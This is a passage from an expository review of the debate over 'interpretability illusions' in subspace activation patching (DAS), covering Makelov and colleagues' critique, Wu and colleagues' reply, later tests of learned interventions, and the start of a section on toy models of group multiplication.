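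An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, by activating a dormant route through it. Makelov and colleagues use this to explain why Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing a layer could work whether or not the fact seemed to be stored there. Conversely, in a longer preprint, Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits with interventions along a single direction, and the match was close in layers 20 to 35. Without the nullspace part, the interventions almost completely failed, scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means that the model assigns all probability to the new fact. None of this is an objection to ROME as an editing method, since the purpose of an edit is to change the model, but a successful edit does not show where the model stored the fact.

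### How common the effect might be

Two tasks in two related models are limited evidence for a general warning. Makelov and colleagues thought the effect was probably widespread, and gave what they call an informal argument for this. They consider a case where one component sends a signal to a later one through the residual stream, and an MLP in between plays no part in the task. Researchers have often found this arrangement, because the mechanisms they have mapped tend to use a few components scattered over many layers.

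Such an MLP should contain both necessary directions, one dormant and one disconnected. It has four times as many dimensions as the residual stream, and *W*_out can write in practically any direction in the stream, so some activation pattern in the MLP would reproduce the signal there. The MLP never produces this pattern during the task, so the direction is dormant. The MLP also receives the signal from the stream, and much of what it computes falls in the nullspace of *W*_out. This gives the disconnected direction, unless the MLP's non-linear function destroys the signal first.

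To check this last point, they tried to recover information about the residual stream from the MLP activations of GPT-2 Small. A linear regression recovered the stream's value along randomly chosen directions with an average *R*² of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. In another test, they shifted the stream one way or the other along a random direction and trained a classifier to identify the direction of the shift. It was right 83% of the time when the shift was a thousandth of the stream's length, and 99.6% of the time when it was a tenth.

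The ingredients of the illusion therefore seem to be present in most layers of GPT-2 Small. These tests don't show how often a search would combine them into a strong patch.

### The case for the word "illusion"

Another possible explanation for the figures on the names task is that the MLP really does carry the signal, in two subspaces whose effects on the output cancel out. Patching the whole MLP would then change both subspaces and leave the output unchanged, while patching only one would change the output. The toy network also fits this description, because the sum and the difference of its first two directions contribute *x* and −*x* to the output, which cancel.

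In the longer preprint, the researchers acknowledged that they had no definition of the true mechanism to judge explanations against. They still thought cancellation was the less likely explanation. They had found such a subspace even in an MLP with random weights, and they doubted that strong signals would often cancel almost exactly. They also argued that nearly every MLP between two communicating components should contain such a subspace, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task.

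These are judgements of plausibility, and they rest on the assumption that MLPs and attention heads are natural units of a network. The researchers supported this assumption with earlier findings that heads mostly process the input text while MLPs mostly handle factual recall. Someone who treated the MLP and the signalling heads as one unit would have much less reason to call the MLP direction illusory.

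The practical advice from Makelov and colleagues does not depend on settling this. They recommend running searches such as DAS at bottlenecks like the residual stream, and checking the result by more than its effect on the final output. Their experiments provide several such checks, including removing the nullspace part of the direction, patching the whole component, and finding which earlier components write to the direction.

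### From forum post to conference paper

The project began in a training programme for AI safety researchers in the summer of 2023, and the argument first appeared as a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post covered the toy network and the names task but not factual recall. Its authors acknowledged that calling the effect an illusion "may be considered a judgment call", and they thanked Geiger, whose method they criticised, for feedback and in-depth discussions.

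A paper for a NeurIPS 2023 workshop added the experiments on facts. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda then released the longer preprint in November 2023. They thanked Geiger again, for help in writing parts of the paper and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative". Geiger is the third of four authors on the version that ICLR published in 2024, though the acknowledgements still thank him. As an author of the criticised method, he had thus influenced the critique before it was published, although no conference rule guaranteed him the opportunity.

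The abstracts became more careful, though not in every respect. The workshop abstract of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes subspace interventions in general as a way both to change a model's behaviour and to explain it, and says that "these two aims diverge". The ICLR abstract limits the problem to "naïve approaches to subspace interventions". The workshop version says it will "present evidence" that the phenomenon is prevalent, while the ICLR version says it will "argue" that it ought to be. The preprint and the ICLR paper also add that subspace patching is not inherently unsuitable for interpretability. But the wording about illusions became stronger. The workshop abstract refers to a potentially "illusory sense of interpretability", while the ICLR abstract says that the naïve approaches can cause "interpretability illusions".

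The ICLR abstract also circulates in different wordings. In the version on ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, Makelov and colleagues say that earlier work on the names task makes it possible to understand where "the ground truth feature" is. In the printed paper they write only "a feature", which is easier to defend because they concede that they cannot define the true mechanism.

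The ICLR paper's acknowledgements include its anonymous reviewers, and an appendix contains figures added during revision, but the caption to the main results table still has a mistake. According to the caption, 100% means no change and higher values mean a less successful patch. The text defines 0% as no change and higher values as more successful patches, and the results make sense only under that definition. A reader who relied on the caption would think the whole-MLP patch, at −8%, was the most successful. The caption in the longer preprint is correct.

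In January 2024, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the 2023 paper's definition.

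## The reply: whether these cases are illusions at all

Wu, Geiger, Huang, Arora, Icard, Potts and Goodman released *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* on 23 January 2024. Five of the seven were defending their own method, DAS, which they had introduced the year before. The group did not dispute the measurements, but they objected to the definition of an illusion and argued that the examples from real networks are artefacts of how the critics trained and evaluated their directions.

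### The row-space test on the toy network

Makelov and colleagues suspect an illusion if a direction loses most of its effect when they remove its nullspace part. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the direction (0, 0, 1) in the toy network with three hidden numbers. This direction is the third hidden number, which Makelov and colleagues describe as the real route from input to output. Wu and colleagues calculated that it loses most of its effect, so the test would wrongly flag a genuine direction as a suspected illusion.

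The calculation is short enough to repeat. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the row space is the line through (0, 2, 1), and the row-space part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). The activations for the inputs 5 and 1 are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), which differ by (4, 0, 4). The dot product of this difference with the row-space part is 0.8. Patching from 5 into 1 therefore adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16), and the output becomes

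0·1 + 2·0.32 + 1·1.16 = 1.8

In this example, patching along the genuine direction has less effect than patching along the supposedly illusory one, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The full patch raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the genuine direction raises it by only 0.8, or 20% of the full effect, while patching along the supposedly illusory direction raises it by 1.6, or 40%.

But both row-space parts are shorter than 1, which accounts for the entire loss. The patching formula uses the direction twice, once to measure the difference between the inputs and once to add it back, so a direction of length *L* produces only *L*² times the effect it would have at length 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and they describe the test as a patch along the subspace "spanned by" the row-space part, which doesn't depend on the part's length. The row-space parts of both directions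 become (0, 2, 1)/√5 when rescaled to length 1. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Both directions keep their full effect, though a footnote in the reply implies otherwise.

| | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the row-space part | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Effect kept without rescaling | 20% | 40% |
| Effect kept after rescaling | 100% | 100% |
| Difference between inputs along the nullspace part, relative to the row-space part | 2.0 | 1.2 |

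Wu and colleagues' objection therefore fails as stated, because the properly scaled test does not classify (0, 0, 1) as illusory. But it does not classify the "illusory" direction as illusory either, which is a problem for the critics. It never could in this network, because the output is a single number. The row space is therefore a single line, and a patch along that line replaces everything the output depends on, so any direction with some effect on the output will pass. The test can only tell directions apart in a network with a larger row space, such as the 768 dimensions in the MLPs of GPT-2 Small. The toy network is useful for illustrating how an illusion might arise, but not for demonstrating that this test detects one.

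The last row of the table is more favourable to the reply. Makelov and colleagues proposed a further check, comparing how much ordinary inputs differ along the two parts. In an illusion, the inputs should differ mainly along the nullspace part. In the toy network, this check makes the genuine direction look more suspicious than the illusory one. The critics had also used the word "illusion" partly because of reliance on a large disconnected component, but (0, 0, 1) has a longer nullspace part than (1, 1, 0)/√2, so a large nullspace part is evidently not a sign of an illusion by itself.

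Scaling cannot explain the results in GPT-2 Small. The row-space part of the MLP direction had a length of about 0.75. Even if the published effect of 13.5% came from an unscaled patch, dividing by 0.75² would raise it to only about 24%, roughly half of the 46.7% for the whole direction. In the search over 100 dimensions, the researchers converted the separate parts to orthonormal vectors, and most of the effect still disappeared.

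### Two correct descriptions of one network

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues make a more general point by rotating the first two axes of the same toy network by 45 degrees, so that the "illusory" direction becomes the first axis. For an input *x*, the three hidden numbers now contribute *x*, −*x* and *x* to the output. Replacing either the first or the third with its value from another input produces that input's output. The hypothesis that the network stores *x* in one place is therefore correct for two different places, one in each set of coordinates.

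DAS is part of causal abstraction, a framework that compares a network with a simpler model by intervening on both and checking whether they behave alike. Wu and colleagues say this framework cannot establish whether the two have the same structure, only that a given set of interventions fails to tell them apart. Testing more parts can narrow the choice of descriptions. For example, patching the second hidden number from the input 5 into the input 1 does nothing in the original coordinates, because that number is 0 for both inputs, but the same patch gives 1 − 5 + 1 = −3 in the rotated coordinates. Wu and colleagues still expect a sufficiently complex network to have several fully correct descriptions, especially when the simpler model has few parts.

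Makelov and colleagues had already conceded the point for the toy network, but they argued that GPT-2 is different, because a rotation that made the MLP direction look genuine would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream. This answer is reasonable if one accepts that an explanation should keep components separate, but it does not refute the view that the outputs alone are compatible with several explanations.

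### Half the logit difference, few changed answers

Wu and colleagues judge alignments by interchange accuracy. The MLP direction in the names task scores 4.2%, which they take to mean that the search found nothing, so the result would mislead nobody.

They also objected to the metric that made the direction look important, the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD). Suppose a model chooses between two names and gives the right one a probability of 0.505. A patch lowers this to 0.5025. The logit difference falls from 0.02 to 0.01, an FLDD of 50%, but the model still chooses the same name with almost the same confidence.

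The arithmetic is correct, but GPT-2 Small gives the right name a much higher probability than it assumes. Makelov and colleagues measured an average logit difference of about 3.3, and a fall of 46.7% leaves about 1.8. Counting only the two names, the probability of the right one drops from about 0.96 to 0.85.

The critics had argued that changing one of several components is rarely enough to reverse an answer, and the reply's own experiments support them. Wu and colleagues searched each attention head of layer 8 separately for the signal about name order, and every head scored 0%. But earlier work had identified heads 6 and 10 as sources of that signal, and the reply's results agree. When Wu and colleagues searched all the heads but one together, the score fell most if the missing head was 6 or 10. Heads 6 and 10 together still scored less than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude, plausibly,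 that the signal is distributed over many heads. But then a component can contribute to the signal and still score 0%, so an accuracy of 4% cannot rule out that the MLP contributes.

Neither metric is sufficient alone. Interchange accuracy misses contributions too small to change an answer, and the FLDD has no natural threshold below which a search has failed. Fixing such a threshold in advance would at least make clear whether the MLP direction counted as a finding.

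### One pair of facts

In the factual recall experiment, patches often did change the answer, so low accuracy can't be used to defend DAS there. Wu and colleagues objected to the training instead. Makelov and colleagues had trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A model that learns from examples should be trained on many of them and tested on new ones, and Wu and colleagues did not endorse training and testing DAS on a single pair.

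Wu and colleagues thought a direction trained to turn "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair of landmarks would probably not work for any other pair. They did not test this, since their own experiments were all on the names task. They also objected that the hypothesis the direction confirms is trivial, because it matches the network to a dummy model that always returns the answer for the input the patch comes from. Many directions could probably produce that match, they argued, and none of them would explain how the network recalls a location.

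This is the reply's strongest objection to the published experiments, and the original paper's results address only part of it. The MLP direction in the names task had worked on unfamiliar texts, so it was not specific to a few examples. Makelov and colleagues had also tested for overfitting directly by training directions in every layer on a dataset with just two names and one sentence pattern. These directions worked considerably better on their training data than on new texts. But in layers where a general search found little, overfitting produced a smaller effect than the researchers had expected. This test used two names in GPT-2 Small, which is a different case from two facts in GPT-2 XL.

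Overfitting and the dormant pathway are compatible explanations. Overfitting may be why the search settled on a particular direction, while the dormant pathway describes how a patch along that direction changes the answer. Overfitting alone does not explain why removing the nullspace part abolished the effect. A single pair of facts is a fair choice for the comparison with ROME, which also edits one fact at a time, but it is a poor basis for claims about what DAS would find when researchers use it as its inventors recommend. In the introduction to the ICLR version, Makelov and colleagues partly concede the objection, writing that the effect seems "strongest when overfitting to a small dataset".

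### Activations that differ without having an effect

Makelov and colleagues had plotted where texts with the two name orders fall along each direction. If the two groups form separate clusters, the direction distinguishes the name orders. Wu and colleagues pointed out that this separation, like a successful linear probe, does not show that the direction causes anything.

The critics have to accept this point, because their account of the illusion depends on it. In the longer preprint by Makelov and colleagues, the nullspace part of the MLP direction separates the name orders better than the row-space part does, but patching along the nullspace part has no effect. They also had causal evidence for the residual-stream direction that they considered faithful. Patching along a similar direction, which they calculated from the name-copying heads, gave an FLDD of 111.5% and an interchange accuracy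 of 45.1%. Removing that direction's nullspace part lowered these only to 106.5% and 40.6%.

The objection has more force against the label "dormant". Even if a plot shows the two groups close together along the row-space part, that part may not be dormant, because later components can respond strongly to a small difference. Patching is the relevant test, and patching the row-space part gave an FLDD of 13.5%. The part was therefore only approximately dormant, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledged.

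### The same results from both groups

Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 Small with the text-generation scripts that Makelov and colleagues had released. They trained each direction on 200 pairs of texts, kept one sentence pattern for testing, and measured interchange accuracy at seven places in every layer. After layer 8, they obtained 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP activations, compared with the 74.8% and 4.2% that Makelov and colleagues had reported.

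Other measurements show that the signal comes from layer 8's attention heads. Accuracy in the residual stream was only 11% before that layer, while the output of its attention heads reached 48%. The inputs and outputs of the MLPs scored 0% in nearly every layer. A joint search over the 16 earlier text positions, one layer before, reached 3%, so the signal was not simply spread across the preceding words. Wu and colleagues also tried Boundless DAS, a variant that learns how many dimensions to patch as well as which ones. It reached 61% in the residual stream after layer 8 and no more than 1% in any part of an MLP.

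Both groups therefore think that attention heads write the name order into the residual stream at around layer 8, and that the MLP there has little or no part in it. Wu and colleagues take the 4% accuracy to show that DAS gets this right. Makelov and colleagues point out that the same search also returned a direction that removes almost half of the logit difference, and that it took further tests to show that the network does not normally use this direction. An illusion requires someone who would draw the wrong conclusion, so whether the MLP direction is one depends on whether that person would have looked at the accuracy or the logits.

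This is a real weakness in the 2023 paper's title, but it matters much less for the paper's practical advice. A researcher who follows that advice by searching the residual stream and checking the result by other means will do what Wu and colleagues did in their own experiments.

### How the two groups dealt with each other

Each group had commented on the other's work before publication. Makelov and colleagues thanked Potts as well as Geiger for feedback on the longer preprint, and Wu and colleagues thanked Makelov, Lange and Nanda for feedback on an earlier version of the reply. Wu and colleagues end the reply by calling the critics' contribution "extremely valuable" and saying that it led to a deeper understanding of DAS.

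Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the ICLR version of the critique, which still had "An Interpretability Illusion" in its title when the conference met that May. The two positions are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest, because someone can defend DAS and still accept a warning against using it naïvely.

The exchange helped the people taking part more than it helped readers. The critique by Makelov and colleagues is in the ICLR proceedings, while the reply appears to have remained a preprint, with a single version dated 23 January. Any unsuccessful submission may have left no public record. The critics do not seem to have published an answer, and their ICLR paper does not cite the reply. Its readers will not learn from it that the inventors of DAS, including one of the paper's own authors, had disputed its central term. No one has corrected the scaling problem in the reply's toy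 calculation, which a referee could have found in a few minutes. Almost three years later, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) still describes the dormant pathway as an interpretation that Wu and colleagues dispute.

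## Later tests: when a learned intervention does more than the network

Makelov and colleagues had argued that a patch can succeed by a route the network does not normally use. Wu and colleagues had relied on interchange accuracy to judge whether DAS had found something real. Later papers tested both premises, mostly on other networks and tasks. Geiger, Icard and Potts, three of the seven people who signed the reply, co-wrote some of these papers.

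### A perfect match for any algorithm

DAS rotates the activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates the result back. The rotation is an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the variables of a simpler algorithm. Rotations are linear, but causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, allows any reversible function as an alignment map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. If alignment maps can take any form, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

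- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Each activation then identifies the input it came from, so the map can work like a lookup table. The map can turn any mixture of coordinates that a swap creates into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

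They also tried to learn such maps in practice, using small reversible neural networks in place of the rotation. One experiment used the names task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names were repeated. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout the model's training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained.

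In another task, a small network took two pairs of items as input and had to distinguish cases where both pairs matched or both differed from cases where only one matched. Intervention accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, but not with non-linear maps. The linear result alone might suggest that the network no longer keeps the separate comparisons in that layer.

The theorem does not cover random networks, because they do not solve the task. The random-network scores are a separate warning that a powerful map can solve the task itself. But those maps were trained on the same names used to test them. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low.

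Wu and colleagues had used linear maps, so these results do not overturn their measurements. The results do mean that high interchange accuracy is evidence only if the map is limited, and even the linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself. The failure on new names, however, supports the reply's objection to training and testing a direction on a single pair of facts.

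Sutter and colleagues saw no principled way to choose which maps to allow. Allowing only linear maps assumes in advance how the network stores information, but dropping that restriction leaves researchers with no rule for how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues thank both Geiger and Potts for feedback.

### Geiger's answer: implementation without explanation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) accepts the theorem and compares it to the "triviality arguments" of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Putnam and Searle had argued that almost any physical system runs almost any program if "running a program" is defined loosely enough.

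Geiger and colleagues are inclined to let contrived maps count, although banning them would be the obvious defence. An experimenter can use even a contrived map to work out which changes to the network will produce which outputs, and they think this is enough to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they deny that every such statement is an explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with untried inputs or after further training.

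Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to do it with pairs of arrows. If the child can't, that algorithm was a poor description of what the child had learned, however well it fitted the original pictures.

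Linearity is then a working assumption that has to be justified by results. Geiger and colleagues think it is plausible because later parts of a system can easily read information stored linearly, so a linear map is more likely to reflect how the system actually works. They know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable stored non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols that way. They expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the task.

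This strengthens Wu and colleagues' point that a complex network may have several correct descriptions, because there is now a reason to prefer the one that predicts more. But it weakens another part of their reply, because high interchange accuracy on examples similar to the training data is no longer enough for an explanation.

Geiger and colleagues also overstate how hard the contrived maps are to find. They write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. In the main experiments by Sutter and colleagues, this was true only of the algorithm that copies the first item. Its accuracy stayed around 50%, which they attributed to the map being too small. Other algorithms gave nearly perfect scores, so the failure on new names is much better support for the argument about generalisation.

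### Activations the network would not produce

Patching can also mislead by creating an activation that no ordinary input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues, including Potts, call such activations divergent in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025).

Divergence is hard to avoid. If the activations for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius *r*, combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a new point at distance *r*√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that combining coordinates this way eventually produces a point outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measure divergence in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's copies,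 and Boundless DAS.

Some of this does no harm. If *f* is the rest of the network's computation, a change *v* is harmless to claims about *f* as a whole when

*f*(*x* + *v*) = *f*(*x*)

for all the activations *x* under study. The set of such changes is the behavioural null-space. The same change may still matter to a claim about some layer inside *f*, so whether a divergence is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

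Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural activations but affects the output after the patch. Grant and colleagues construct a network that adds up three hidden units and answers "class A" if the total is positive. Ordinary class A inputs activate the first or second unit and never the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input can change the answer to A, as expected, but for one such input only the third unit is active. The experiment appears to confirm what makes an input class A, although no class A input uses the third unit.

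The damage may also go undetected. In an extended version of the network, the patched input still gives class A when a number supplied by the context is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it gives class C. Without the patch, a context number in that range would never produce class C. An experiment that tested only values below 0.75 would miss this.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the variable values the patch is meant to produce, and they penalise the patched activation for differing from this average in position or direction. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training using only a version of the penalty reduced the distance between patched and natural activations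 from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned alignment transferred better to classes not seen in training. But they have no general test for harmful divergence and concede that a smaller divergence may still open a hidden pathway.

The new paper gives some support to both earlier papers. The critics' dormant direction hardly varies between ordinary inputs, so a patch that moves an activation far along it is divergent by definition. The reply was right that a large nullspace component is not a flaw in itself. Potts's involvement in the new paper is also consistent with the reply, which disputed the critics' cases but allowed that well-supported cases might be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

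### The whole activation as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a patch along one direction never moves an activation further than copying the whole activation would, so a hidden pathway can open after a movement of ordinary size. They compare effects on the output instead of the size of the movement. Their reference is whole-state patching, which copies the complete activation at one place from one run into another. It involves no training, so its effect is one that the network itself produces from that place.

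The comparison is clearest at the readout, the last layer's activation at the last word. The network computes its answer from this activation alone, so copying all of it has the same effect as replacing the whole input. Copying only a single direction found by DAS often has a larger effect, which is odd because the whole activation contains that direction.

The explanation is geometrical. Let Δ be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and let *w* be the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each number in the activation. To first order (that is, ignoring curvature), patching along a direction *d* of length 1 changes the output by

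(*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ)

If a researcher divides the activation space into directions at right angles to each other, the effects of those directions add up to the total effect, *w* · Δ. One direction's effect can exceed the total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

If Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1), copying the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and *w* changes it by 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway patch has a larger effect than copying the whole activation because it also moves the activation 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the two inputs do not differ.

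Now let *w* be (0, 1). Patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5. The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant, so this is the form of illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. It is the extreme case of a much more common problem, in which patching a direction changes the output more than patching the whole activation does.

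The example is also relevant to the other explanation they had considered, that an MLP carries a signal in two parts that cancel. The −0.207 only undoes a movement that neither input causes, yet it looks like a cancelling signal. Apparent cancellation can therefore come from how the researcher divides the activation, though this does not rule out real cancellation in GPT-2 Small.

If all pairs of inputs share the same direction for *w*, the best single direction has

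½(1 + 1/cos *θ*)

times the effect of the whole, where *θ* is the angle between *w* and the average Δ. For tasks with two possible answers, the median angle at the readout was 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

### Changing only the training objective

DAS normally trains with cross-entropy. This loss keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so it rewards directions that do more than the network does. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at the readout in 14 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and compared cross-entropy with a squared error that penalises any departure from the effect of replacing the whole input.

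With cross-entropy, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. With squared error and the same starting directions, DAS ended a median of 3.0% from the reference.

Elsewhere in the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and text region in six small models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly stronger effect at 16,489 of them. In one film review, copying the whole activation at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching the DAS direction produced 86%. When they held the later attention weights at their unpatched values, the effect of DAS also fell to about 9%, because the learned direction had worked mainly by increasing attention to the patched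 word. Across all the places tested, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the excess of DAS over whole-state patching, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching itself.

At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another region of the text. These cases look like the critics' illusion, but most of the effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

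Inside the network, changing the loss helps only if its target is right. When squared error was used to match the full effect of the input, the excess was still nearly as large as with cross-entropy. When it was used to match the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, the learned effect came close to that value. This shows that the size of a learned effect depends on the objective, but it is hardly a new way to measure the network, since the researcher has to know the answer before setting the target.

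Even an untrained direction can produce more than the whole-state effect. The average difference between activations and the average gradient each gave about 90% of that effect, while the direction halfway between them gave 211%.

### What the reference means for each side

Wu and colleagues had blamed poor training data for some of the critics' results. Overfitting cannot be the general explanation for the excess, because on test prompts from RAVEL, a benchmark of factual attributes, cross-entropy DAS had more effect than the whole in 223 of the 224 cases in which some direction clearly could. But the excess often disappeared when the test pairs were constructed differently from the training pairs or used a different template, because then no single direction had much more effect than the whole.

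Interchange accuracy, the measure preferred in the reply, often doesn't show when DAS moves the output further than whole-state patching does. In 317 of the 1,103 readout cases, DAS moved the output further, but both methods got every test pair right.

The results are also a problem for the critics. Their residual-stream direction, which they considered faithful, has a larger effect than the reference, just as the MLP direction does. In their toy network, the supposedly illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so comparing effect sizes would not flag it.

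Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore leave open whether an effect larger than the reference is an illusion or a sign of latent structure. They recommend reporting every learned effect beside the whole-state effect at the same place, and not treating the excess as further evidence about that place. Their recommendation is close to the critics' original advice to patch the whole component as a check. It is a sensible minimum, but their own reference can miss a signal that the network spreads more widely, because they copied only the last token of each text region and combined at most two regions.

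### CausalGym re-examined

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, ranks seven methods for finding where a model handles points of grammar. Two of its three authors, Arora and Potts, had signed the reply. The benchmark measures how far each method's patches move the model's output on 29 tasks, and DAS scores well above the others.

CausalGym also published scores for whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the DAS scores by these and found median ratios between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. They then rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models. The entire gap between the two methods came from DAS exceeding the effect of whole-state patching at the places DAS had chosen, so there was no sign that DAS had found better places.

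They also found that CausalGym's released code swapped the text positions of the two inputs, a bug that affected 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the remaining methods did so in 76 of 600 cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code and re-ran the 19 tasks at five model sizes. Linear probes and differences of means now scored about as well as whole-state patching, and DAS still scored higher than every other method. They reported the bug to the CausalGym team.

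The original paper had already suggested that DAS scored highly largely because it trains on the model's outputs. It also reported a second score that subtracts the result on a control task with arbitrary labels. On that score, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task at only the two smallest of nine model sizes. Tanyel and Ayvaz did reproduce one of the benchmark's substantive findings, the path traced through a model for words such as "ever", which need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence.

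### Changing two places at once

Patching the whole state at one place still does not show how that place interacts with others. Circuit explanations often reuse an effect measured for one component to predict what happens when another component changes too. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026), a NeurIPS workshop poster, examines when this is justified.

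Suppose component A feeds component B, and *a* and *b* are their outputs. In an idealised linear case, patching A makes B recompute its output as *b* = *ma* + *c*. Patching B leaves A at its original value *a*₀. A researcher who patches one component at a time never sees any other combination, so the term

(*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*)

is zero in every experiment. Two explanations that differ by any multiple of this term fit all the data equally well. If the possible explanations are polynomials of up to the third degree, patching one component at a time misses 30% of the dimensions in which they can differ. With five components it misses 71.4%. The reply had argued that a set of interventions may fail to separate different descriptions of a network, and this puts a number on it for a simple case.

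The solution is to change both components. Write *Y*(*u*, *v*) for the output when A has the replacement value *u* and B the replacement value *v*, and 0 for a component held at its original value. Then

*Y*(*u*, *v*) − *Y*(*u*, 0) − *Y*(0, *v*) + *Y*(0, 0)

is zero if B has the same effect whether or not A has changed.

Kadu and colleagues ran this test on the names task in GPT-2 Small, with the heads that signal name order as A and the name-copying heads as B. In the median run, changing A altered B's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, though the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, the deviations stayed below both preset limits for all eight sentence templates. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory because a planned comparison with unrelated heads failed, as most control measurements were too close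 to numerical noise. They also forced the output of the name-copying heads in every run, so the test does not cover how the name-order signal changes what those heads write.

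## What counts as the mechanism: rival accounts of the same network

Sometimes a later paper proposes a different mechanism for behaviour that an earlier paper explained. The earlier account may be false, because the network does not carry out the steps it describes. It may be incomplete, because the network carries out those steps but they don't fully determine its output. Or both accounts may be right at different levels of description, just as "it multiplies" and "it adds repeatedly" can both be true of one calculator.

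The clearest case concerns small networks that learn to multiply in a finite group. Three teams studied almost the same network between 2023 and 2024 and published three accounts of it.

### Multiplying reorderings of cards

A group is a set with a rule that combines any two members into a member of the set. The rule must be associative, one member must leave the others unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The six reorderings of three cards form a group. Swapping the first two cards of ABC gives BAC, and swapping the last two then gives BCA. The same swaps in the opposite order give CAB, so the order matters. Mathematicians call this combining multiplication.

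Most of the experiments used the 120 reorderings of five cards, which form the group S₅. The network receives two reorderings and has to pick their product from the 120. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on one input to a number that depends on the other, and a function called a ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. The outputs are weighted sums of the results. During training the network first memorises its examples and only much later gets the remaining pairs right, which suggests it has found a general method.

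### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the method uses representations. A representation assigns a matrix *ρ*(*g*) to each member *g* of the group so that *ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*b*) = *ρ*(*ab*). It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. In their account, the network looks up *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*), multiplies them in the hidden layer, and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

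tr(*ρ*(*ab*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹))

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when *c* = *ab*, because the product is then the identity matrix. In the "standard" representation of S₅, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, the score is the number of cards that *ab* and *c* put in the same place, minus one.

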